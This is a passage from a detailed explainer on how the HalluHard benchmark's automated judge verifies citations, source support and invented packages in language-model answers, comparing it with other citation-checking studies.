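1. A language model called the planner reads the claim and its citation and writes a search query.
2. Serper, a commercial service that supplies Google search results to software, returns five candidate pages.
3. The judge opens up to two web pages and one PDF from the candidates and extracts their text.
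4. The planner decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the planner writes a new query and the search starts again, for up to five rounds.
5. The judge cuts the text into blocks, and an embedding model selects the blocks most relevant to the claim, up to a total of about 1,500 words.
6. GPT-5-mini, with its reasoning mode switched on, reads the selected blocks and gives a verdict.
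7. If GPT-5-mini can't decide, the claim goes to a model that has its own web search.

SAFE retrieves at most 15 snippets for each fact, from five searches with three results each, while HalluHard's judge can open up to 15 documents for each claim, from five rounds with three documents each. In practice the judge should need far fewer, because the planner can stop after one round if the first search finds the cited paper. The planner can also change its query based on a failed search. For example, if a paper's full title returns nothing useful, the next query might use the authors' names and the year.

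For legal claims, the judge's prompt requires a web search for everything except abstentions. The judge should prefer official court websites and statute collections, and can use free databases such as CourtListener and Justia as secondary confirmation.

The embedding model in step 5 converts a piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they use different words. A common way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

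cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Software can compute it between the claim and each block of a long document, then keep the highest-scoring blocks. This is much cheaper than having GPT-5-mini read the entire document.

GPT-5-mini is also one of the models HalluHard tests. It had a hallucination rate of 92.6% on the research questions when it had to recall papers from memory, with minimal reasoning and no web search, but as the judge it has the evidence in front of it. It can also read PDFs, which Fan and colleagues note that the tested models with web search could not open directly from the links they retrieved. Many research papers are mainly available as PDFs.

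### The leptoquark claim

One of the research answers, about leptoquarks, shows what full text adds. Leptoquarks are hypothetical particles that can turn quarks into leptons and vice versa. (Quarks make up protons and neutrons, and leptons include electrons and their heavier relatives, muons.) The answer claimed that certain leptoquarks contribute to a rare decay in which a particle called the Bs meson turns into two muons. It said they can do this "at tree level", meaning through the direct exchange of a leptoquark, or through loops, which involve more complicated chains of short-lived particles.

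The answer cited *Physics of leptoquarks in precision experiments and at particle colliders*, by Doršner, Fajfer and colleagues (2016), a review whose main text is more than 90 pages long. SAFE rejected the claim. Its snippets showed only that this was a general review of leptoquark physics, and according to its explanation, it had not retrieved the full text. HalluHard's judge accepted the claim because it found a discussion of rare B meson decays in the review.

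The abstract would not have been enough, because it mentions B meson decays only as one item in a list of measurements that constrain leptoquarks. The relevant section starts nearly 40 pages in. There, Doršner and colleagues explain that in the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, rare decays of this kind happen only through loops, if at all, whereas leptoquarks could cause them at tree level. A few pages later, they specifically discuss the decay of the Bs meson into two muons.

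The judge therefore has to combine two passages. The first explains how leptoquarks affect rare decays in general, and the second identifies the Bs decay as a rare decay. A page-long table and several equations separate the passages, so a selection could include only one and leave GPT-5-mini with incomplete evidence.

The loop part of the claim is harder to confirm. In the same section, Doršner and colleagues describe one type of leptoquark that affects a related set of decays only through loops, and they call another loop effect negligible. The judge's explanation does not distinguish loops from direct exchange. Direct exchange is clearly supported, but a strict reader might want more evidence on loops before accepting the whole claim.

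Fan and colleagues looked at the cases where their judge correctly decided whether a source supported a claim and SAFE did not. In half of them, SAFE had too little context. The others were caused by differences in how strictly the two judges interpreted the wording, which reading more text would not fix.

### Where the search can still fail

Many journal articles and textbooks are behind paywalls. The judge treats a page that won't load as a technical problem and doesn't count it against the model. But a publisher's page for a paywalled article usually loads and shows the abstract. If the judge treats the abstract as all the available evidence, it may reject a correct claim about a detail in the results section. This is more likely for research papers than for US court rulings, which free databases often publish in full.

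The limit of about 1,500 words, or roughly four pages of ordinary text, creates a similar risk. The judge would see only a small fraction of a document as long as the leptoquark review. The evidence for most claims about a single finding should fit easily within the limit. But checking a claim that summarizes an entire paper, or says that its authors never considered something, may require far more text than the judge can read.

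The embedding model can also select the wrong blocks. It measures whether a block is about the same subject as the claim, not whether the block supports it. An introduction that lists every topic in a paper may score higher than a dense paragraph containing the result, particularly if that paragraph is mostly symbols. The judge would then find no support for the claim in a relevant document, and flag a correct statement.

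Sometimes the search doesn't find enough evidence. In a check of legal claims, this was the most common reason the judge wrongly rejected a citation, as it did with *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that a newer checker, which compares claims with the wider research literature, can also miss critical evidence when its search is incomplete.

The fallback, a model with its own web search, is meant to catch difficult cases, but it receives only claims that GPT-5-mini leaves undecided. In *Chapa*, the judge answered with a definite "no" when it should have left the claim undecided for lack of evidence, so the claim never reached the fallback. The fallback can also bring back the problem with snippets, because a model that controls its own search may not open any pages. Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model released after HalluHard,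 relied on snippets alone in 53.6% of its searches when it used OpenAI's built-in search tool.

A judge can have the right page and still reach the wrong verdict. In the experiment with sports claims, the smaller model qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims even with the current page in its prompt. Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal calculations on similar questions. In the failures, the correct club from the page scored higher at first, but the outdated club from training scored higher by the final layers. A judge could make a related mistake with a famous book or case by relying on its training instead of the retrieved text. GPT-5-mini is a stronger model, so its error rate may be much lower.

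HalluHard also searches the live web, where pages move, change and disappear, so two groups grading the same answers months apart may get different verdicts. *VeriFact* (2025) addresses this by storing complete web pages with its benchmark, so every checker works from the same evidence. HalluHard couldn't store everything in advance, because nobody knows which sources a model will cite.

### Why Gemini's search is missing

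Fan and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro only without web search, because the judge could not open the links from Gemini's search mode. That mode ran through Vertex AI Search, a Google service that returns redirect links instead of the pages' own addresses. The researchers also tested the open-weight models only without search, because the developers' interfaces didn't offer it.

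Only two of the 17 configurations had web search, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro's average hallucination rate was 61.9%, close to Claude Opus 4.5's. Search halved Claude's rate, but the results don't show whether it would do the same for Gemini.

### Cost and time

Fan and colleagues report that their judge takes about as long as one based on OpenAI's web search and costs about a third as much. The Serper searches for ten answers cost about $0.11, and the rest of the cost is for GPT-5-mini. The 17 configurations gave a total of 15,300 answers to the legal, research and medical questions, so at that rate the searches alone would cost about $170.

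SAFE was much more expensive in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, at $0.49 and 28.7 minutes per answer when it checked facts one after another. At that price, 15,300 answers would cost about $7,500. Much of the cost comes from the number of facts. The biographies in their evaluation contained about 44 facts each, which means around 220 searches per biography, while HalluHard checks at most five claims per answer. SAFE cost about one cent per fact, and HalluHard's judge may not be cheaper per claim, since it reads much more text for each one.

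BAFE cut the cost to $0.07 per answer, mainly by skipping the web search whenever Wikipedia supported a fact. HalluHard can't use this shortcut, because it has to check the cited source.

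## Checking that the cited source exists

Once the judge has its evidence, it checks whether the cited source exists and whether the citation describes it correctly. Fan and colleagues call this check reference grounding, and the result is "Yes", "No" or "N/A". The published rules for this check are the ones for legal claims.

### The exact-match rules

A citation passes only if the judge can find the source online and every detail in the citation matches the record. For a court case, the details can include the names and order of the parties, the volume and first page of the law report, the court, the year and the exact page that supports the claim (the pinpoint). For an article, they include the author, title, journal, year, volume and page range. The judge checks only the details that the citation contains, so leaving one out does not count against the model.

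*Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon*, 145 U.S. 285 (1892), the case about statements of a person's plans, can show what this means in practice. The numbers mean that the case begins on page 285 of volume 145 of the United States Reports, the official collection of Supreme Court decisions. The citation would fail if a model wrote:

- 1893 instead of 1892, because the correct details earn no partial credit;
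- 145 U.S. 258, because the judge may not correct even an obvious typing error;
- only "the *Hillmon* case", because the Supreme Court ruled on the same dispute again in 1903, and an ambiguous citation fails.

The judge must list the details that failed. It may also note what the model probably meant, but the verdict stays "No".

If the reference fails, the judge marks the claim as a hallucination and records its content as unsupported too, without comparing it with the source. A model that states the *Hillmon* rule correctly but gives the wrong year therefore gets the same verdict as one that invents a case. Every reference failure also counts as a content failure in the separate failure rates that Fan and colleagues report.

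### Two real sources that failed

One research answer cited a 1992 article by Heller and Hollabaugh in the *American Journal of Physics* and gave its pages as 637–644. The judge rejected the citation because, according to its explanation, the publisher's records list the last page as 645. A human annotator accepted 637–644. Even if the judge was right about the last page, a reader could easily find the article from the authors, journal, volume and first page.

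The other disputed citation is *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 339 F.3d 388, 390–91 (5th Cir. 2003). The case is real, but the judge rejected it because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers in the third series of the Federal Reporter ("F.3d"), which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. The judge had found the opinion on FindLaw, a free legal website, with its docket number and date, August 5, 2003. The human annotator confirmed the citation and found the relevant discussion on the cited pages.

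In both cases the judge followed its instructions to fail a citation if any detail is wrong or "cannot be verified". *Chapa* therefore failed because of this rule as well as the search.

Both sources exist, so neither citation is fabricated. The first citation contains at most a small error, and the second contains none. HalluHard's judge still labeled both "hallucination", the same verdict as for an invented court case. Fan and colleagues present both verdicts as mistakes by the judge.

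The rule on ambiguous citations probably distorts the results less. Most of the ambiguous citations in the research answers gave only an author and a year. The two human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether such a reference should pass, but they always agreed that the source did not support the claim, so the claim would have counted as a hallucination either way.

### When a page won't load

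The prompt includes an exception for technical problems. If the judge can't verify a source because the web server refuses access (error 403), has no page at that address (error 404), or takes too long to respond (a timeout), the judge gives "N/A" for both reference and content, and the claim does not count as a hallucination.

Some exception is necessary because many publishers block automated visitors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, had an automatic judge re-examine 6,852 citations that a database check had accepted as real. The judge could not decide on 188 of them, and 45 of its explanations for these mentioned blocked access, such as a 403 error. Those 45 are only 0.7% of the citations, but the count leaves out any blocked pages that the judge didn't mention.

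A 404 error is harder to interpret. The page may have moved or been deleted, but a made-up address on a real website usually returns a 404 too. Suppose a model cites a guideline that NICE never issued and invents a web address for it. If the judge gets a 404 and treats it as a technical problem, the judge will miss the fabrication. If the judge searches for the guideline's title and finds nothing, it should answer "No".

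The prompt supports both results. It requires the judge to search the web and fail any source it can't find, but it also lists 404 errors among the technical problems and doesn't specify which rule prevails. The order of the steps favours "No", since the search comes before the step for technical problems. The paper's main text also favours "No", since Fan and colleagues treat a source that nobody can locate as a clear hallucination.

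This problem is more likely to affect guidelines, reports and ordinary web pages than court cases, because a volume and page number identify a case without a web address. Fan and colleagues don't report how many claims received "N/A", so the published results don't show how often invented addresses went undetected. They could catch more of them by having the judge search for the title after every 404, and by allowing "N/A" only if there is other evidence that the page once existed, such as an archived copy.

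### Citation errors and fabricated sources

Other researchers studying citations in 2026 distinguished errors from fabrications in different ways. Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue (the journal or conference) as real, with a metadata error. But if a citation combines one real work's title with another work's authors, Naboulsi counts it as fabricated, because no such work exists. Court cases get an extra check. If the legal database CourtListener has no match for a case, the software first labels the citation "unverifiable", and a judge with web search then examines it, so a failed lookup alone would not have made *Chapa* a fabrication.

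*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives most weight to the title. For academic works, every word of the title must match, but capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphens may differ. The judge is more lenient about authors, who may appear in any order, with initials, or shortened to "et al." The year may differ by up to two if a preprint (a version posted before formal publication) later appeared in a journal. The judge never receives the page numbers, so it would have no reason to reject the Heller and Hollabaugh citation.

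*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looks for references that nobody can trace. Its software compares only titles and flags a reference if the similarity to the best match is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows a difference of about one or two words in a long title. In the paper's study of published papers, people then checked every flagged reference by hand.

The table applies these rules to four kinds of mistake.

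| Mistake | HalluHard | Naboulsi | Shi and colleagues | Software by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last page wrong by one | Fails | No stated rule | Passes | Passes |
| Year wrong by one | Fails | Passes, as a metadata error | Passes if a preprint explains it | Passes |
| One word wrong in a long title | Fails | No stated rule | Fails | Usually passes |
| Correct title, but another work's authors | Fails | Fabricated | Fails | Passes |

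Xu and colleagues ran their software on 2.2 million references in papers from eight computer science conferences. It flagged 2,530, and sixteen people spent about a month checking them. More than half, 1,301, were valid. Another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. The researchers classed 136 of the invalid references as errors and 603 as "ghosts", which they could not trace to any published work.

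An example of an error is a citation of "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", by Kenny and Keane. The paper exists, but its real title is much longer and spells out the abbreviations. An example of a ghost is "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", which a 2025 conference paper credited to Alex Brown and James Wilson. No database contained such an article.

Another error raises a problem for HalluHard's definition of hallucination. Sixteen of the papers cited AugMix, a well-known paper on image recognition, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues think the mistake may have come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. A model trained on those papers could learn the wrong title and repeat it. The citation would then be grounded by Fan and colleagues' definition, because the model's training knowledge supports it, but it would still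 fail the exact-match rule.

### Checkers that reject real references

Even models with web search often fail exact matching. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three such models for references to 931 papers in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. Most of the faulty references had one or two bad fields, and only 1.0% took several details from a different paper. HalluHard would fail fewer of these references because it ignores missing details, which Rao and Callison-Burch count as errors.

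They used simple matching rules for most fields and a language model for the rest. A human annotator then relabelled 521 of the fields the model had judged and agreed with it on 80.4%. When the two disagreed, the model was usually stricter. Of the 158 fields it marked as fabricated, the human considered 44 partly correct and traced another 16 to a different real source. Many of the disagreements were about publication type. If a reference labelled a journal article "misc" (miscellaneous), the model marked the label as fabricated, while the human gave partial credit.

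The model also tended to treat a preprint's DOI, a permanent identifier for a document, as belonging to a different paper from the published version. HalluHard's research questions could cause similar errors because they come from arXiv, where many papers are preprints of later journal articles. A citation that gives the preprint's year and the journal's name matches neither record exactly.

Naboulsi's judge also rejected too many citations. In a sample checked by hand, it was right about 48 of the 60 citations it called fabricated. It was right more often when it accepted a citation that the database check had rejected or left undecided (43 of 45). Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

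The same judge also became stricter during the study. It called 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of questions and models hardly changed. During the second period it more often gave a verdict without checking anything. It later went back to checking as much as before, but still called close to 50% of citations fabricated. A judge may therefore apply the same rules more or less strictly from one month to the next.

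Shi and colleagues found that a model's strictness can also depend on which references it receives. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the 3,586 real references in one test set, but 48% of the 2,889 in another, which came from actual papers and had messier formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 94% of the real references in the first set and 26% in the second. Shi and colleagues' own system, which searches the web and scholarly databases before it decides, rejected about 4% and 5%, respectively.

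Xu and colleagues reported the worst results. They gave 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On average, they accepted only 30% of the valid references and identified 46% of the invalid ones. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting 94 of the 100.

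That 38% doesn't measure the accuracy of HalluHard's judge, which receives search results and documents before it gives a verdict. Xu and colleagues switched on web search through a third-party service, and they warn that this may not have activated the models' full search tools. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result is a good reason not to let a model decide from memory whether a reference is real.

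### The case for and against strictness

In law, a reader who looks up the wrong volume or page finds a different case, and may waste time before discovering that the right one exists. Strict rules also prevent the judge from accepting an invented citation by matching it to the most similar real case, a mistake that lenient checks make. When Naboulsi examined 20 citations that the database check had accepted as real, only 12 should have been accepted.

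Exact details, such as the right volume and page numbers, are also evidence that a model isn't guessing. This supports giving credit for correct details, but one wrong detail doesn't necessarily mean the model invented the source.

The main objection to strict matching is that it penalizes more detailed citations. If a citation contains k details and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole citation is correct with probability pᵏ. With seven details and p = 0.97, this is 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81, so almost one citation in five fails even though the model gets only 3% of the details wrong. With three details, about 9% fail. In practice the difference is probably smaller, because errors tend to occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time.

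HalluHard's instructions for legal answers include giving pinpoint citations, which makes this problem worse. If the model had cited *Chapa* by only its name, court and year, the judge could have confirmed everything from the copy on FindLaw. The model failed because it followed the instructions and gave a more specific citation.

Strict matching is a sound test of whether a citation is accurate in every detail, but a poor way to count invented sources. Fan and colleagues could report invented sources separately without changing the rules, because the judge already has to explain each "No" and list the details that failed. They could sort these verdicts into sources the judge couldn't find, details that were wrong and details it couldn't confirm. This would be most useful for models without web search, whose references fail far more often.

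## Checking that the source supports the statement

If a citation passes the check on its details, HalluHard's judge compares the statement with the source. Fan and colleagues call this check content grounding. (If the reference has already failed, the content fails automatically.)

### Full support or none

The legal prompt sets out strict rules:

- The source must fully support what the answer attributes to it.
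- If a statement has several parts, the source must support every part.
- The judge may not infer details that the source does not state.
- A paraphrase passes only if it is clearly equivalent to the source and adds no detail or certainty.
- Partial support counts as a failure.

Suppose a court wrote that a type of contract clause "may" be void, and a model cites the court for the claim that such clauses are void. The claim has the right subject and source, but it fails because it is more certain than what the court wrote.

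For legal claims, the judge can compare the statement with the text of the ruling or statute, or with an authoritative summary. A summary is quicker to check, but it may leave out a qualification the court made or a detail the model reported correctly.

Under the rule on compound statements, a sentence that credits one source with several findings can remain a single claim, so a model's sentence structure affects the share of its claims that the judge flags. For example, an answer might report six findings from one paper and get one wrong. The judge should flag one claim in six if each finding has its own cited sentence, but one in two if the model puts the same findings, with the same error, into two sentences of three.

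### Three statements that partly match their sources

In the SimpleQA example, the judge confirmed the citation but labeled the target model's description of the benchmark partly fabricated, because the phrase "time-sensitive knowledge" contradicts the SimpleQA paper. This was the only error it found in the description, but it failed the whole claim. That is reasonable, because the error would lead someone looking for a test of current knowledge to choose the wrong benchmark.

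The other two examples are harder, because the sources don't contradict the statements. One comes from an answer about teaching physics. It cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck on the "growth mindset", the belief that people can develop their abilities. The answer advised teachers to treat struggle as part of learning and to ask guiding questions, such as "Can you draw a diagram?", instead of solving the problem for the student.

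The judge found the general advice in the book, but not the physics questions or the exact instruction to teachers, so it rejected the claim. The human annotators and a rival judge based on OpenAI's web search accepted it. The rival judge treated the questions as illustrations of Dweck's advice.

Fan and colleagues count this as a mistake by their judge, but the verdict follows the printed rules because the answer added detail. The judge went too far only in objecting that the questions were not "verbatim", which the rules don't require. The disagreement is about how much of a sentence a citation covers. A teacher would probably assume that the physics questions were the model's own examples, but nothing in the sentence marks them that way. If the model had put them in a separate sentence without a citation, HalluHard would not have checked them.

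In the other example, the judge was too lenient. A legal answer cited the *Zatarain's* ruling, which concerns the trademark "Fish-Fri". US law protects a name that merely describes a product only if buyers associate it with one seller, whereas a name that hints at the product is easier to protect. According to the answer, the ruling sets out a general approach to puns and double meanings, based on the name's "primary commercial impression".

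The judge accepted this claim and pointed to the pages where the court treated the misspelling in "Fish-Fri" as descriptive. The human annotator rejected it because the court had ruled on one misspelt name and had not set out a general approach to puns. A lawyer who relied on the answer would attribute to the court a test it never stated. The judge broke the rule against inference, and its explanation repeated the phrase "primary commercial impression" as if it were part of the court's reasoning, so the wording of the claim may have influenced how it read the ruling.

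One answer added classroom questions that did not change Dweck's advice, and the other added a general approach to puns that changed what the ruling stands for. Both additions break the written rules, but people rejected only the approach to puns, and the judge rejected only the classroom questions.

Fan and colleagues found errors in both directions elsewhere. Their judge was sometimes too strict, insisting on exact terminology, and sometimes too lenient. The two human annotators also disagreed about how strict to be. Raising or lowering every model's score therefore can't correct the errors.

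### How often models misreport real sources

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separate failure rates for references and content. The last two columns of the table are derived from those rates.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Content fails, reference doesn't | As a share of claims whose reference doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% | 64% |
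| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% | 24% |

Let r be the share of claims whose reference fails and c the share whose content fails. If every reference failure also counts as a content failure, then c − r is the share of claims whose reference is correct but whose content the source doesn't support. Dividing by 1 − r gives the last column.

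This assumes that the unpublished research prompt contains the same automatic-failure rule as the legal prompt, and that the judge followed it. The overall hallucination rate, h, provides a check. A claim counts as a hallucination if either part fails, so h − r should give the same result without relying on the rule, as long as all the rates cover the same claims. In the order of the table, h − r is 47.2%, 46.2%, 45.4% and 22.6%. These figures are all within 1.5 percentage points of the derived ones, so the assumption seems sound.

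Fan and colleagues conclude that content failures are far more common than reference failures. The automatic rule guarantees part of this result, because it prevents the content rate from being lower than the reference rate. The difference was modest for Opus 4.5 without search, with 45.3% of claims failing on content alone and 38.6% on the reference. The evidence is much stronger with search, where 45.2% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims failed on content alone and only 6.4% on the reference.

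Among claims whose reference didn't fail, the share with unsupported content fell with search from 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. The share of all GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that failed on content alone barely changed, but this understates the benefit of search. Far more claims had a valid reference with search, and only those claims could fail on content alone.

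Some of these failures are probably judging errors, because the judge may have had access to only an abstract or missed the relevant passage. Because the rules are strict, some of the failed claims also differ only slightly from the source.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models without search do better on references than on content because paper titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. The models with search couldn't open PDFs directly, which also limited how well they could check details.

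Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT did, while GPT retrieved more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why the models' content failure rates differ. Encyclopedia articles are easy to open and state general facts plainly, so a model can summarize them with less risk. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore come partly from its choice of sources and not only from more careful reading.

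Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a larger study, *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search and graded 761,495 of the resulting citations. Anthropic's models misrepresented their sources in 12.9% of citations, compared with 43.8% for OpenAI's. But Anthropic's models cited unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question, in 31.3% of citations, compared with 11.7% for OpenAI's. GPT-5 also cited research papers about twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

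Part of that gap may come from how Seo and colleagues collected the statements. Anthropic's software returns the passage that relies on each source, but for OpenAI the researchers took two sentences around each citation marker, which may include text that the source was never meant to support. The researchers' software also failed to retrieve many PDFs, so the comparison largely excluded them. Since a large gap remained, unopened PDFs are unlikely to be the whole reason the two companies' models differ.

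### Kinds of support

HalluHard's yes-or-no verdict is the same for a word-for-word quotation and a loose but acceptable paraphrase. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) argues that readers need to know how a source supports a statement as well as whether it does.

In one test, four commercial AI systems were given a report from an invented company, Acme, with total revenue of $847.2 million, and asked what its revenue was. One system gave only the figure, one quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote "revenue" where the report had "total revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. HalluHard would probably pass all four answers. But if the user asks whether Acme is doing well, the model has to decide what counts as doing well, and a strict judge could reject any answer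 that the report doesn't state outright.

Read literally, HalluHard's ban on inference would rule out even simple logic. If the source is "The cat sat on the mat", the statement that an animal sat on the mat would fail, because it relies on knowing that cats are animals. Medical answers often need steps like this. A model should be able to cite a guideline for adults over 65 when the patient is 70, for example. In practice the judge has to decide which inferences are obvious enough to allow, and the prompt has no instructions for this.

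Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling each statement with its relation to the source, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction or support that depends on extra assumptions. The claim about puns in *Zatarain's* would be an induction, since it infers a general approach from a single case. A reader who saw that label would know to check the ruling before relying on the claim.

Nobody has yet tested these labels. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference can be said to depend on an unstated assumption, so annotators might struggle to apply the labels consistently. They also cite research in which very detailed grading instructions brought language-model judges only slightly closer to human judgments. Adding more rules to HalluHard's prompt might therefore do little to prevent verdicts like the ones on Dweck and *Zatarain's*.

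An older scheme they describe, AttrScore, has only three labels: the source supports the statement, the statement goes beyond the source, or the two conflict. Even these labels would separate the SimpleQA claim, which conflicts with its source, from the other two claims, which go beyond theirs.

### Graded verdicts

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the check on Chinese legal research reports into existence (whether the cited authority is real), fidelity (whether the report describes it accurately) and applicability (whether it supports the point for which the report cites it). HalluHard's content check combines fidelity and applicability.

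One of the examined reports cited a real appeal judgment about a family's property agreement but misrepresented the ruling, which is a failure of fidelity. According to the report, the court had treated a clause in the agreement as a gift contract. In fact, one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected it.

Another report claimed that a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement is exempt from the right to revoke a gift. It cited an article of China's Contract Law that sets out this right and lists a few exceptions, none for divorce agreements. The article is real, but it doesn't support the claim, so this is a failure of applicability. HalluHard's judge should reject both claims, but its verdict field would not show that one misread a judgment and the other misapplied a law.

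Li and colleagues score each of the three parts from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. A minor omission does not lower the score, a key omission or an overextended inference scores 0.5, and a clear contradiction scores 0.

Seo and colleagues use a five-level scale instead:

- 5, supported: the source contains the claim.
- 4, amplified: the answer makes the claim broader or more certain than the source does.
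- 3, contradicted: the source argues the opposite.
- 2, misattributed: the source has only loosely related material.
- 1, fabricated: the claim isn't in the source.

The table shows where HalluHard's three examples would probably fall on these scales, although neither team graded them.

| Example | HalluHard's judge | Human annotators | Li and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
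| SimpleQA, with one invented property | Rejected | Not reported | Clear conflict, 0 | Contradicted, 3 |
| Dweck, with added classroom questions | Rejected | Accepted | Full marks | Supported, 5 |
| *Zatarain's*, with a general approach to puns | Accepted | Rejected | Overextended inference, 0.5 | Amplified, 4 |

The Dweck claim does better on both scales than under HalluHard's rules. Seo and colleagues tell their judge to accept minor additions, such as an everyday example, if the main claim holds.

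A graded scale still needs weights or a cut-off to produce a single score, and these choices can be questionable. Seo and colleagues count only levels 1 and 2 as failures, so a statement that reverses what its source says does not raise their failure rate, which is 30.6%. The rate would be 38.8% if they counted everything short of full support as a failure, as HalluHard does. Li and colleagues give half marks for an overextended inference, which is also hard to justify in general, since such an inference might do as much damage in court as an invented case.

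Seo and colleagues graded 61.2% of citations as supported, 24.5% as fabricated, and the remaining 14.3% as somewhere in between. This suggests that a yes-or-no verdict loses little information about most citations. HalluHard probably has more borderline claims, because its rules reject small additions that Seo and colleagues accept, and because its research questions require more technical detail.

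Software may also be worse at choosing the right grade than at spotting a problem. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts legal answers, checks each claim against the passage it cites, and labels the claim supported, partial, unsupported or miscited. For example, it gave "partial" to the claim that either party could end a contract for a serious breach, because the cited clause mentioned breach but not "either party".

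Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Qian and colleagues used the 131 on which the annotators agreed to test the checker. It flagged 88% of the claims that the annotators considered less than fully supported, and 80% of its flags were right. But it chose the annotators' exact label only 45.8% of the time, and "Miscited" was the least reliable label. The annotators applied the labels fairly consistently, agreeing with each other on 88.5% of the full sample.

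Other graded systems matched people much better. The judge used by Li and colleagues gave the same label as a legal expert in 86% to 96% of cases, depending on whether it was checking fidelity or applicability and whether the source was a law or a case. The judge used by Seo and colleagues matched the majority of three annotators on 90.5% of 200 citations. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Qian and colleagues chose equal numbers of claims for each of their checker's labels, which gave the difficult labels more weight than they would have in ordinary use. Li and colleagues had also refined their labels and prompts with help from the expert who later checked the results. Graded labels can therefore work, but they need to be tested separately.

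A yes-or-no verdict's main omission is severity. HalluHard counts an invented drug dose and an added classroom question as one hallucination each. The verdict also doesn't register improvements that still leave a claim unsupported. GPT-5.2-thinking's content-only failures stayed at about 45% of claims when it had web search, and the published rates can't show whether those failures became milder, shifting from invented findings to slight overstatements.

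In return, HalluHard avoids arbitrary weights, and a model gets no credit for a legal or medical statement that is only mostly right. Qian and colleagues' results also suggest a simple flag can be useful even when finer labels are unreliable. HalluHard could keep its verdict and separately count partial support, missing support and contradiction. Its judge already gives a reason for each verdict and described the Dweck claim as "partially supported".

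Such reasons can help a model correct its work. Li and colleagues had a language model revise 72 reports using feedback from their checks. The average citation score rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when the feedback covered only whether the sources existed, and to 0.89 when it also covered fidelity and applicability. The revised reports cited fewer authorities, with about half as many court cases after the full feedback, so part of the gain came from removing citations. The experiment didn't test yes-or-no feedback on each of the three parts, which might have worked as well as the graded labels.

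## Checking code for invented packages and functions

Coding answers contain so few citations that the extractor would find almost nothing to check. Fan and colleagues therefore skip the extractor and use a different judge, a language model that reads each coding answer as a whole. Their released software has a separate mode for this, called `coding_direct`.

HalluHard's judge reads the whole answer instead of checking each function call separately, so it can see functions that the program itself defines. Suppose an answer in Python defines a function called `clean_dates` and calls it ten lines later. A judge that checked only the call would search the web for that name, find no documentation, and report an invented function.

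This solves the problem within one answer but not across a conversation. The printed prompt has a slot for a single answer, but none for the question or earlier turns. Coding conversations tend to start with a request to build something and then move to fixing one part of it, so a third answer may call `clean_dates` without repeating its definition. The judge would then have to guess where the function came from. This may cause some answers to be flagged wrongly, but it can't be the main source of flagged answers, since the hallucination rate for coding falls in later turns.

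### Three kinds of fault

The judge looks for three faults:

- **Installation:** the answer tells the user to install a package or version that does not exist. For example, `pip install requests==99.0` names a real Python package but a version that nobody has released.
- **Import:** the answer tries to load something that a package does not contain. The line `from math import median` fails because Python keeps its median function in a different module, `statistics`.
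- **Function use:** the answer calls a function, or gives it an argument, that does not exist. Python's `math.sqrt` calculates square roots, but `math.sqrt(16, digits=2)` fails because the function has no `digits` argument.

Installation and import need separate checks because the two names can differ. Python users install `PyYAML`, for instance, but import `yaml`.

The prompt's function category is broader than these definitions because it also includes "incorrect claims about behavior". In Python, `numbers.sort()` sorts a list in place and returns `None`. If an answer says it returns a sorted copy, the judge should flag that claim, even though the function exists. If the answer only contains the code `ordered = numbers.sort()`, it makes the same mistake without stating it. One judge might call that a false claim about behaviour, and another might call it an ordinary bug.

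Ordinary bugs don't count in this check. A program that calculates an average by dividing by the wrong number can pass as long as its packages and functions are real. One mistaken comment can cause a failure, even if the program works perfectly.

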